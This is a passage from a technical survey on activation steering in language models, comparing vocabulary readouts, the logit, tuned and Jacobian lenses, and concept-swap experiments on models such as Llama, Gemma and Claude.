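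Drift looks more important when we measure changes at the end of the network. The average changes to the final hidden state caused by vectors from all layers but the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, so vectors that look unrelated in the middle of the network change the final hidden state in similar directions. We would expect this if each vector was close to a common target direction carried back to its own layer by J^T, which differs from layer to layer.

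The last layer's vector was the exception, with a cosine of only about 0.21 to the other vectors' effects. It works much like an output row. Its closest match in the vocabulary was "To" (cosine 0.37), and it mainly raised the probability that the answer would start with that word. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement. The trained vector one layer earlier acts partly on W_U directly and partly through the last layer's MLP, as described above. In Llama 3.1 8B, too, the second-to-last layer's vector kept about 70% of its benefit when it bypassed the last layer's attention.

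Llama's last-layer vector was less tied to single words, with a cosine of at most 0.12 to any output row. The best match among so many rows can look meaningful by chance. If Llama's roughly 128,000 output rows pointed in random directions in its 4,096 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector would still have a cosine of about 0.07.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared mean-difference vectors for habits of reasoning models, such as backtracking or expressing uncertainty, with every row of the input embedding and unembedding matrices. In a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the vectors from the first layers closely matched input embeddings. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the similarities were more even across layers. The Llama result probably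 reflects the words themselves, since sentences in which the model backtracks often start with "Wait". Venhoff and colleagues therefore avoided Llama's early layers and steered at layer 12. Mean differences computed from the same texts can thus represent a particular input word at one layer and a habit of reasoning at another.

Hidden layers do seem to have a stable relation to the output rows. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* transferred steering vectors from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one, using a linear map fitted only to the two models' output rows. The transferred vectors still steered behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. The map should have failed if each model had rotated its hidden layers in its own way relative to its output rows. But it would still work if both models had drifted in the same way, which is plausible within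 one family, so the result doesn't show that directions stay the same from layer to layer.

### When the content changes

The best direction for steering can also change because the model has moved on to the next step of a problem. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts about a conference between January 13 and March 13, which "is the same time as between May 13 and", in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. To answer "July", the model has to work out the unstated two-month offset and add it to May.

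Arora and colleagues computed one set of directions for the offset and another for the answer, using a method they show is equivalent to taking differences of means. Steering with the offset directions shifted the answer by the expected number of months, mainly at layers 15–17. From layer 18 on, this had much less effect, and steering with the answer directions worked instead. Deleting the parts of the hidden state that the directions came from had its effects at the same layers. They found a similar sequence in the other models they tested, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

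The hidden states stayed organised by the offset long after layer 17, so you could still have read the offset from them, but the model had stopped using it at that position. They were also organised by differences that the task doesn't need, such as March versus May. Deleting those differences had little effect at any layer.

The offset directions don't seem to be tied to the names of months, since directions computed from a similar question about hours of the day also shifted the answers about months. So steering works best with a direction for "two steps later" at layer 16 and with a direction for "July" at layer 18. The best steering directions at the two layers would therefore differ greatly even if the direction for each concept stayed the same.

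## Using vocabulary readouts to predict where steering works

A mean-difference vector can steer well at one layer and have no effect a few layers away, and people usually find a good layer by trying many. Using the logit lens to guide the search takes less compute, since it needs no training and only one run of the model per prompt. It could help even where output rows are bad steering directions, because the rows would only be used to choose a promising vector or layer.

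### Choosing vectors by the tokens they promote

The idea goes back to Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They decoded the fixed vectors that MLPs add to the residual stream, called value vectors, into tokens. In GPT-2, annotators could assign 37% of the value vectors' top tokens to a shared concept, against 16% for random vectors. The researchers then picked ten value vectors by hand whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their weights at a high value. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting text. When they used an automatic toxicity rating to choose the ten vectors instead, the share fell only to 52.7%, so harmless top tokens were not enough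 to make a vector useful.

Autoencoder features pose the same selection problem, because a feature that decodes to "primary" may not make the model write "primary". Arad and colleagues give each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens to which its direction decodes most strongly. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most that also appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. The score is the increase in

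(1 − r/V) p

where p is that token's probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary.

Dropping all features with output scores below 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Keeping every feature from the later layers already gives about 0.8, so some of this gain comes from removing early-layer features, which rarely influence the output. More importantly, the score and the measure of success are based on the same 20 tokens, so some agreement between them was inevitable.

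A fairer test is AxBench, a benchmark on which another language model judges whether the steered text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The results for Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 2, were:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

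Filtering improved the score 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31 compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold gain they describe is relative to the benchmark's original scores of 0.191 and 0.140.

A high output score also doesn't guarantee that a feature promotes its main word. One feature at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B decodes to "contact" and has an output score of 0.215, but steering with it makes the model write "lenses", which is further down the feature's list of decoded words. The model seems to continue as if "contact" had just appeared in the text. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) improved steering on three models by ranking features according to how much they change the model's confidence in its tokens.

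### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens to choose layers and concepts rather than vectors. The method needs prompts with known one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". The main measure, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the right answer first in the whole vocabulary:

A_lin(l) = (number of prompts i for which the top token of W_U norm(h_l) is the answer t_i) / N

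To steer towards a target answer, Billa added the usual mean difference to prompts with other answers. The effect, ΔP, is the rise in the target token's probability.

Billa built 25 families of prompts to compare concepts fairly, each with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, and could measure steering in 24 of them. The table gives the rank correlation between a family's highest A_lin across layers and its largest ΔP.

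| Model | All binary families | Families with A_lin above 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In many families both numbers are close to zero, which raises the correlations in the first column. The second column leaves those families out. The correlation remains strong in three models but is only moderate in the other two, which have 9 and 12 families left.

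A_lin also predicted the best layer for a given concept, with correlations of 0.63–0.92 across layers. However, both A_lin and ΔP rise with depth. On five broader sets of prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the pooled correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after Billa controlled for layer number (using a slightly different type of correlation). Steering at the layer with the highest A_lin, excluding the last layer, achieved at least 99.6% of the best possible ΔP on all five sets. Always steering at the second-to-last layer achieved 100%, 99.6%, 100%, 92% and 79%. For these tasks, most of the benefit comes from steering late, which doesn't require a lens.

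The usual rule of thumb is to steer in the middle of the network. Billa tested this with a vector meant to replace London with Paris. Adding the vector at layer 13 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, where A_lin was zero, left the completions unchanged. At layer 22, where A_lin was 0.20, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering OLMo-2-1B-Instruct similarly had no effect at layer 8 of 16 but redirected the answers at layer 13.

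The middle-layer rule does fail here, but the test only required the model to write "Paris". A vector that only makes that word more likely would pass this test and still fail one like the spider-to-ant swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Three regimes, one of them doubtful

Billa also trained a small MLP at each layer to correct the hidden state before applying W_U. Comparing the MLP's accuracy with A_lin gives three regimes. If the MLP's accuracy is low, the model doesn't represent the concept yet and no steering method can work. If the MLP's accuracy is high but A_lin is low, the model encodes the concept nonlinearly, so steering with mean differences fails, but other methods, such as autoencoder features, might work. If A_lin is high, steering with mean differences works.

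The middle regime, where an MLP succeeds and the raw rows fail, is the doubtful one. The rows are the wrong directions for reading, but the encoding could still be linear, because a simple rotation by later layers would produce the same gap. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, a tuned lens, which is only an affine map, raised accuracy on geography questions from 26% to 70%.

Billa replies that the tuned lens makes concepts readable only 2–5 layers earlier, while the gap between the MLP and the raw lens can be 18 layers. But the MLP may be solving part of the task itself. It passed 50% accuracy at layer 1 on sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", and it may have done so by learning which day follows Wednesday.

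Steering can fail even where a concept is linearly readable. A trained linear classifier separated target from non-target prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. Billa concludes that for steering to work, the concept must align with the unembedding matrix W_U in particular.

### What else A_lin could be measuring

With two equally common answers, A_lin can reach 0.5 even if the lens can't tell them apart, because a lens that always ranked "even" first would be right half the time. No binary family in Gemma-2-2B scored above 0.495. A high score there may therefore only mean that one of the two answer words has reached the top of the ranking. (In Llama 3.1 8B, the Europe/Asia family scored about 0.7, so in that case the lens did distinguish the answers.)

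This could explain the surprising result for even and odd numbers in Gemma-2-2B. A_lin was 0.27, well above the level at which Billa expects steering to work, but steering raised the probability of "odd" by less than 0.01. When the mean-difference vector was decoded, "odd" ranked below 13,000th place.

That vector was also short, with a length of 14, compared with 113 for Europe/Asia. The experiment didn't match step lengths, so a concept could seem hard to steer just because its vector was short. Among the eight binary families for which Billa lists lengths, the rank correlation with ΔP is 0.90 for length and 0.67 for A_lin. Eight families are too few to say which predicts ΔP better, and separating the two would require steps of matched length.

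The last-layer results are also a problem, because the logit lens should reproduce the model's own predictions there. A_lin for geography was 28% in Gemma-2-2B, while the model itself was right 60% of the time, and in Qwen A_lin fell almost to zero. Billa attributes the drop in Qwen to a mismatch in normalisation. But the final normalisation is the correct one for the last hidden state, so an error such as applying it twice seems more likely. Such an error may also explain why steering geography at the last layer had almost no effect.

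### Predicting a token with a token

Billa explains the success of A_lin by decoding the steering vector. If C stands for the final normalisation followed by W_U, then approximately

C(h_l + d) ≈ C(h_l) + C(d)

so adding d should raise the tokens to which d decodes. The target token's score in C(d) did correlate with ΔP, at 0.73–0.84 in three models. But like the logit lens itself, the formula keeps only the skip path.

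A_lin therefore predicts success partly because of how the experiment defines success. ΔP is the probability of one fixed token, and the skip path raises that token's logit whenever the steering vector has a positive dot product with its unembedding row. The comparison with the tuned lens fits this account. The tuned lens was most accurate on analogies and sequences at layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at that layer had only 8% (analogies) and 47% (sequences) of its effect at layer 24, where the raw lens was most accurate.

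Billa steered with mean differences throughout and used A_lin only to help choose the layer, so these results don't show that the output row is the right vector to add. In the tool-choice experiments, output rows and mean differences worked best at different depths, so a layer that is good for one may be bad for the other.

### Goals that are not a fixed word

Vocabulary readouts fail to predict where steering works when the right word changes from prompt to prompt. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested function vectors on 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or past tense, in six models. The vectors worked best at layers 2–8, but the answers were readable with the lens only around layers 28–32. Some vectors that produced over 90% correct answers decoded to incoherent tokens. Success still depended on which tokens the model output, but a vector that makes the model give the opposite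 of *any* word can't work by pointing along the vocabulary direction for "cold". Later layers have to combine the vector with the word in the prompt.

In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the lens hardly ever found the answer at any layer. This is weaker evidence than the difference in depth, because the lens was applied to runs without steering. If the answer is missing even at the last layer, the model would not have output it, so there may have been nothing for the lens to find until the steering vector was added.

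Personality traits are similar, because the answer that fits a trait is "yes" to some questions and "no" to others. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering Llama 3 8B at layer 15 of 32 made its answers more conscientious. Steering at early layers changed little, and steering at some other layers made the answers worse.

Steering late can be the wrong choice when the measure of success doesn't involve particular tokens. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) used a separate classifier to rate the joy in texts by Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers. Adding joy vectors at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.55. Adding one at the last layer raised it by 0.02, the same as a random vector. The paper reports this as a 26-fold difference, but the comparison is between steering at four layers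 and steering at one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. Still, steering worked at earlier layers than those where the logit lens ranked the emotion's name highly, so choosing layers by A_lin would probably have meant steering too late.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found a similar pattern for refusals. They selected autoencoder features with a version of the output score, then looked for the smallest steering strength at which each feature raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. In Gemma-2-9B, 3% of features at layer 20 of 42 never reached this threshold, compared with 46% at layer 36. They used the same range of strengths at both layers, so longer hidden-state vectors at layer 36 could account for some of the difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, every feature reached the threshold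 at both layers tested, 15 and 23.

Clear vocabulary readouts can coincide with worse steering. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained single vectors to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. At lower and intermediate layers, the vectors recovered most of the gain but decoded to no particular set of words. Vectors near the output decoded to words of contrast and reconsideration but worked less well.

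### Predictors that don't use the vocabulary

For goals like these, one can look for good layers by examining the activations themselves. In a test on refusal, Billa replaced A_lin with a measure of how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. This measure correlated with the steering effect at 0.95 across eight layers of a small Llama model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise found, across 36 behaviours, that steering worked better where the mean-difference direction separated the two sets of activations more clearly.

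In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead measured how closely activation differences from separate prompts agree in direction. They steered three models towards 20 concepts, such as apathy or a habit of cooking metaphors, and had a language model judge the texts. The best layer varied widely between concepts. When they searched only the 15 layers with the most agreement, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to come within 5% of the best result. The narrower search made the final result noticeably worse in 8 of 60 cases.

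Nguyen and colleagues score layers by how widely the individual differences spread around their mean. On Llama 3 8B, steering at the highest-scoring layer raised the average probability of trait-consistent answers from 77.6% to 83.4%. Steering at a random layer raised it to 80.0%. On Qwen2.5-7B, no method of choosing a single layer raised this probability by even one percentage point.

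## The Jacobian lens: carrying token directions back to earlier layers

We can adjust a token's direction to suit each layer, instead of searching for a layer where the unadjusted direction steers well. As derived earlier, J^T w_t is the adjusted direction for a single text, but it changes from one text to the next, so it doesn't give one fixed direction for "cat" at layer 20. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, averages J over many texts to get one direction per token and layer.

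### Building the lens

Take a text, a position p in it, and a position q that is either p itself or comes later. The Jacobian of h_L at q with respect to h_l at p gives the first-order effect of a small change at p on the last hidden state at q. Averaging gives one square matrix per layer:

J_l = mean over texts, p and q ≥ p of ∂h_L(q) / ∂h_l(p)

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data. Each backward pass through the network gives one row of the matrix, for every layer at once. A model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries therefore needs 4,096 passes per batch of text, but only once. After that, a readout costs one extra matrix multiplication:

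JLens_l(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

With J_l = I, this is the logit lens. With J_l replaced by a trained affine map, it is the tuned lens. The rows of W_U J_l are the J-lens vectors, one per token:

v_t = J_l^T w_t

The lens's logit for token t is v_t · h_l, apart from the normalisation's divisor. One can also use v_t to edit the hidden state, either by adding a multiple of v_t or by removing the state's component along it.

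To first order, a small step d raises the logit of t by (J^T w_t) · d on a single text, and by v_t · d on average over texts and positions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that v_t is therefore the steepest first-order direction on average. Another direction may be much steeper on any particular text.

### What the average keeps

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many texts because a Jacobian from one text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is doing in that text. For example, if a text asks for the capital of France, making the hidden state represent France more strongly raises the score for "Paris", so J^T w_Paris from that text would partly be a direction for France. Averaged over a thousand unrelated texts, links like this should mostly cancel, while the link between a concept and its own name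 remains because it recurs.

Because the J-lens uses an average Jacobian, it can only correct for drift that texts have in common. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the average may resemble none of the Jacobians that went into it. In the two-dimensional model from earlier, suppose the later layers rotate vectors 60 degrees anticlockwise on half of all texts and 60 degrees clockwise on the other half. The average of the two rotations is 0.5 I, which doesn't rotate vectors at all, so the J-lens would give the same ranking as the logit lens and be wrong about every text. If the layers instead applied the same rotation on every text, the average would be that rotation and the J-lens would always be right.

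The average also runs over later positions. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions p and q with q ≥ p, and p and q are the same in only 128 of them. The skip path contributes only to those 128, because it stays at one position. Much of J_l therefore describes what attention carries to later words, and v_t is a direction that makes the model more likely to say t at some point, though not necessarily next. But Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that a small fraction of the pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' squared size. Pairs that link a position to itself are especially prominent in later layers.

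Few of the other design choices made much difference. Gurnee and colleagues tried medians instead of means, left out positions with unusually long hidden states, and restricted the average to present or to future positions. Two choices had small effects:

- On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default lens stops at the second-to-last layer. Including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts, possibly because that layer specialises in fine-tuning the next-token probabilities.
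- Blocking gradients through the attention patterns sometimes increased the effect of interventions. With this change, a step at p can alter what attention copies but not where it looks.

The J-lens beat the other two lenses with an average over just ten sequences, and going up to 1,000 brought only modest gains. This makes the cancellation problem less worrying, because if the later layers treated the same direction very differently from text to text, an average over ten sequences should be mostly noise.

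### The angle between a token's two vectors

J-lens vectors become more similar to raw output rows in later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine between v_t and w_t is near zero in the first third of the network, climbs to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% of the depth, and approaches one in the last few layers. It equals one at the target layer by construction, because no layers remain to carry the row through. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the rise comes later. Zahedi and colleagues measured 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

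A raw row with a cosine of 0.7 to the J-lens vector has 70% of the average first-order effect of a J-lens vector of the same length. In the first third of the network, the raw row should have almost no such effect. Yet in Zahedi and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, adding the raw row at the answer position made the chosen word the top prediction in at least 90% of cases from layers 6–8 onwards, whereas the J-lens vector did so only from layers 22–30. These experiments, however, measured only the next token, which the skip path reaches directly. The J-lens averages over everything the model might write from that position on, and the best direction for that average can be a poor one for the next token.

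According to Gurnee and colleagues, the early J-lens vectors all lie in a small subspace, while the output rows spread over the whole space. If the subspace had 1% of the dimensions, a typical output row would have only a tenth of its length inside it, which would limit its cosine with any J-lens vector to about 0.1. So the early Jacobian may be discarding most of the space, in addition to any rotation, and the near-zero cosines in early layers also don't mean that each word has its own, completely different direction there.

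Similar vectors don't guarantee similar readouts either. Between 38% and 58% of the model's depth, the cosine between the J-lens vector and the output row rises to 0.7, but the J-lens and the logit lens still rarely agree on the top token. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of the J-lens vector's squared length is perpendicular to the output row, and hidden states at these depths evidently have large components in those perpendicular directions. From about 62% of the depth onwards, the two readouts converge, and the logit lens begins to show intermediate concepts too.

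### Noise in the first third

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens gives mostly uninterpretable readouts, much like the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether this is a fact about the model or an artifact of the lens. The early layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form that J_l can't decode, since one matrix has to approximate nearly the whole network.

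One relevant experiment doesn't use the lens. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a weighted mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country towards the other as they changed the weights. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other at some threshold. This suggests that something in the model itself changes at the depth where readouts become legible. But when the input was a single country, the J-lens showed its name after only a few layers, so earlier layers already contain some information that the lens can read.

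Other work suggests that the lens is at least partly to blame. Yan and colleagues used J_l to linearly predict the final hidden states of Qwen3-8B, and the error grew with layer l's distance from the output. *U-Space* (2026) describes the R-lens, a variant that changes the backward pass so that errors build up less, and says it reads earlier layers more cleanly. In Gemma-3-4B, Zahedi and colleagues could typically read which state a city is in from the hidden state at the city's name by layer 7, a fifth of the way up, though the same lens gave formatting tokens for many ordinary words at such depths. An early-layer readout without the word "spider" is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

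### Comparing the three lenses

To compare the lenses as reading tools, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: two-hop facts, associations, multilingual questions, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes, and typos. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept with a single-token name. They chose one position to read and counted the concept as recovered if its token was among a lens's top k at any layer. The score combines results over a range of k.

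The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop facts and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the reading position was a full stop or a line break, where the likely next token has little to do with the concept.

A concept counts as recovered if it appears at any layer, so the scores don't show how early each lens finds it. Single prompts give some idea. In one, Sonnet 4.5 has to get from "Mars" to the answer "red". With increasing depth, the top J-lens token is "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the depth it gives fragments like "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the depth onwards. The difference between the J-lens and the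 logit lens can be small, and Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens very useful in practice. In a tutorial, *J-Space* (2026), Gemma-3-4B is given a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

The tuned lens can skip to the answer this early because hidden states often indicate what kind of word is coming, and the lens shows the most likely word of that kind at every layer. Intermediate concepts sometimes remain lower in its ranking, as "Mars" does at some layers.

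The J-lens also did better in intervention experiments. On the two-hop prompts, removing the intermediate concept's J-lens vector had about twice the effect of removing either of the other lenses' directions. But the edits weren't matched for size. If hidden states have larger components along J-lens vectors, removing them is a bigger change, which may explain some of the difference. Swapping one concept for another is a more specific test, because the output has to change to one particular answer. Swaps with J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other directions in all three Claude models tested.

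Later layers also respond strongly to J-lens vectors in general. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the MLP of the following layer and measured the length of its output. In the middle of the network, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did, while the vectors that the preceding layer's MLP neurons write produced outputs no longer than random directions did. Some of the J-lens vectors' effect follows from their definition, because multiplying an output row by J_l^T stretches it along the directions that later layers amplify. A comparison with raw output rows would be more informative, but the paper doesn't include one.

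### The worst predictor of the next token

On ordinary text, however, the tuned lens predicts the model's next token best at every depth. The J-lens predicts it worst, doing worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

Gurnee and colleagues regard this as "a feature rather than a defect". They didn't build the lens to predict the output. In the question about the spider's legs, a lens that ranks "spider" first at the end of the prompt is wrong about the next token because it reflects the intermediate concept. Averaging over later positions also shifts the lens away from the next token, since it gives weight to words the model might produce much later.

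That is a reasonable defence, but a lens with random weights would also predict the next token badly, so the case for the J-lens rests on the recovery scores and the interventions. This makes the J-lens harder to check than the tuned lens, which can be scored on any text by comparing its output with the model's own prediction. To score the J-lens, someone has to know in advance which concept the model should be representing, so the tests are limited to prompts with an obvious hidden step.

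### Swapping the spider for an ant

The coordinate swap exchanges two concepts in a hidden state and leaves everything else alone. Let s be the token to take out and t the token to put in. The part of h_l that lies in the plane of v_s and v_t can be written as c_s v_s + c_t v_t, and the swap exchanges the two coefficients. In matrix form, with V = [v_s v_t],

c = V⁺ h_l

h_l' = h_l + V(σ(c) − c)

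Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ swaps the two entries of c. The pseudoinverse is necessary because J-lens vectors are not orthogonal, so a hidden state with a large "spider" component also has a positive dot product with the "ant" vector.

Multiplying this out gives a simpler form:

h_l' = h_l + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

The swap thus adds a multiple of v_t − v_s, which is the output-row difference w_t − w_s carried back to layer l. Earlier, this turned out to be the most effective direction for raising one token relative to another. Unlike ordinary steering, the swap sets the strength according to how much of each concept the hidden state already contains.

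For example, let v_spider = (1, 0, 0) and v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0), where the third entry stands for everything else. Suppose a hidden state has 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant".

| | "spider" | "ant" | Hidden state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 3 | 0.5 | (3.3, 0.4, 5) |
| After the swap | 0.5 | 3 | (2.3, 2.4, 5) |
| After a swap of double strength | −2 | 5.5 | (1.3, 4.4, 5) |

Before the swap, the hidden state's dot product with v_ant is 2.3, but 1.8 of that comes from the overlap with "spider". The double-strength swap in the last row leaves more "ant" than there was "spider" originally, and a negative amount of "spider", so it no longer simply exchanges the two.

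In the real experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the two concepts at every token position in Sonnet 4.5 and, as told at the start, the answer changed from "8" to "6". They describe the swap as clamped, which presumably means that the coefficients keep their exchanged values across the chosen layers. (A fresh exchange at each layer would undo the previous one.)

Another swap changed a rhyme the model had planned. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model was going to end its next line with "the coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" before that line began. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", so it did more than raise the probability of "light" at the end of the line.

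A third swap bears on whether models work in English. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "小" (small), Sonnet 4.5 answers "大" (big), and the J-lens shows "big" and "bigger" at intermediate layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to "长", the Chinese word for "long". This goes further than the Llama-2 readouts, because the later layers acted on the edit. But the J-lens vectors for "big" and "大" may well lie close together. If they do, the swap edited a concept that both words share, and the English vector was only one way to reach it.

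### Fifty two-hop questions

For a systematic test, the researchers took 50 two-hop questions and swapped each intermediate concept for a random one from the same category. A swap succeeded if the answer that fit the new concept became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Such swaps could also work by inserting the answer directly, since the J-lens vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the concept's vector had worked only by bringing in the answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

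An experiment with arithmetic rules out this explanation more directly, at least for one problem. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 works out 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing "42" with "63" made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing "21" with "63" made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Both replacements inserted the same number but led to different answers, so the number's vector can't simply have contained the answer. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

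Swapping the inputs 4 and 17 had essentially no effect on the answer. The model seems to do the first addition in some form that the J-lens vectors for these numbers don't capture.

The researchers also checked the lens against activation-derived directions on this problem, in Opus 4.5. For each intermediate number, they computed the mean hidden state over prompts where that number had some other value, subtracted the mean for its true value, and added the difference at one layer at a time. Changing the 21 flipped the answer at around 71% of the model's depth but had no effect much earlier or later. Changing the 42 worked at around 79%, and changing the final answer worked only in the last few layers. Each number first rose to the top of the J-lens readout at the depth where changing it worked. On this problem, a token-derived readout correctly predicted the depths at which an activation-derived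 direction would change the answer, although the researchers had to know beforehand which number to look for.

### One vector for many questions

If v_France stands for France in general, the same swap should work whatever the question. Replacing France with China changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Gurnee and colleagues extended this test to countries, months, animals and number words. For each category, they tested all 12 ordered pairs of four members on four questions, for a total of 192 swaps.

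The new answer came first in 76 of the 192 cases, and in 101 when the swaps were twice as strong. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, swaps between months or between animals in 34 of 96, and swaps between number words in none. Most of the 34 were months. A country's J-lens vector behaves like a general-purpose representation of that country, but the same isn't true of everything with a one-word name.

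When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, though the new one often appeared lower in its ranking. Failures were concentrated where the hidden state had a low cosine similarity with the original concept's J-lens vector before the swap. Countries had the highest cosines and number words the lowest. The researchers interpret the cosine as a sign of how strongly each concept is present in the form that the lens reads.

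At least some of these failures may have a simpler explanation. The length of the swap's step is proportional to c_s − c_t. If the hidden state contains little of the original concept along v_s, the swap barely changes that state and will fail whether or not later layers would respond to the new vector. The 25 additional successes at double strength fit this explanation. Adding v_t − v_s with the same length in every category would show whether the failures come from short steps or from later layers not responding to the new vector.

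For number words, Gurnee and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may handle small numbers through a separate mechanism, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for their names. Some tasks don't depend on J-lens vectors even when the concept is clearly readable. For example, swapping the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one doesn't stop the model from continuing a passage in Spanish.

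### The same word at two depths

An experiment with 63 sentences suggests that v_France does not have the same function at every layer where the lens works, even though J_l is meant to correct for changes in a token's direction. Each sentence hinted at something without naming it. One, for example, described a trip with "croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower". The model then had to name either the country described or a country that was *not* described. Gurnee and colleagues removed the hidden states' component along the J-lens vector for the implied answer, here "France", in one of two ranges of layers.

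| Layers edited (% of depth) | Naming the country | Naming a different one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38–54 | Almost unaffected | Wrongly says "France" about five times as often |
| 75–92 | Says "France" less often | Says "France" even less often than before |

In the later range, the vector seems to prepare the model to output "France", and removing it makes the word less likely under either instruction. In the earlier range, the model seems to need the vector to identify which answer to avoid. Removing the vector for another member of the same category from those layers increased mistakes much less, so general damage to the hidden state doesn't explain the result.

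A token's direction, even after correction for depth, can therefore have opposite effects on whether the model outputs the word. At the earlier layers, removing the "France" direction from the hidden state makes a model that is avoiding the word more likely to output it.

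## Splitting activation-derived concept vectors into a token part and a remainder

The tool-choice experiments used raw output rows to split mean activation differences, so they did not show whether rows carried back to the right layer would matter more. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on other concepts. They computed concept vectors from activations, split each vector into the part a few J-lens vectors could account for and the remainder, and tried to swap concepts using each part alone.

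### Fitting a vector with a few tokens

Their first concept vectors come from prompts that ask the model to tell the user about something, such as rugby. They take the hidden state just before the reply begins and subtract the mean over 100 other concepts. To split the resulting vector x, they look for a short list of tokens whose J-lens vectors add up to something close to it:

x ≈ c_1 v_1 + … + c_k v_k, with every c_i ≥ 0

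Trying every possible list would take far too long, so they use gradient pursuit, which adds one token at a time:

1. Find the token whose J-lens vector has the largest dot product with the part of x not yet accounted for (at the start, all of x).
2. Add it to the list and adjust the coefficients to reduce the error, keeping them all at zero or above.
3. Subtract the new combination from x and repeat with what is left, until the list has k tokens.

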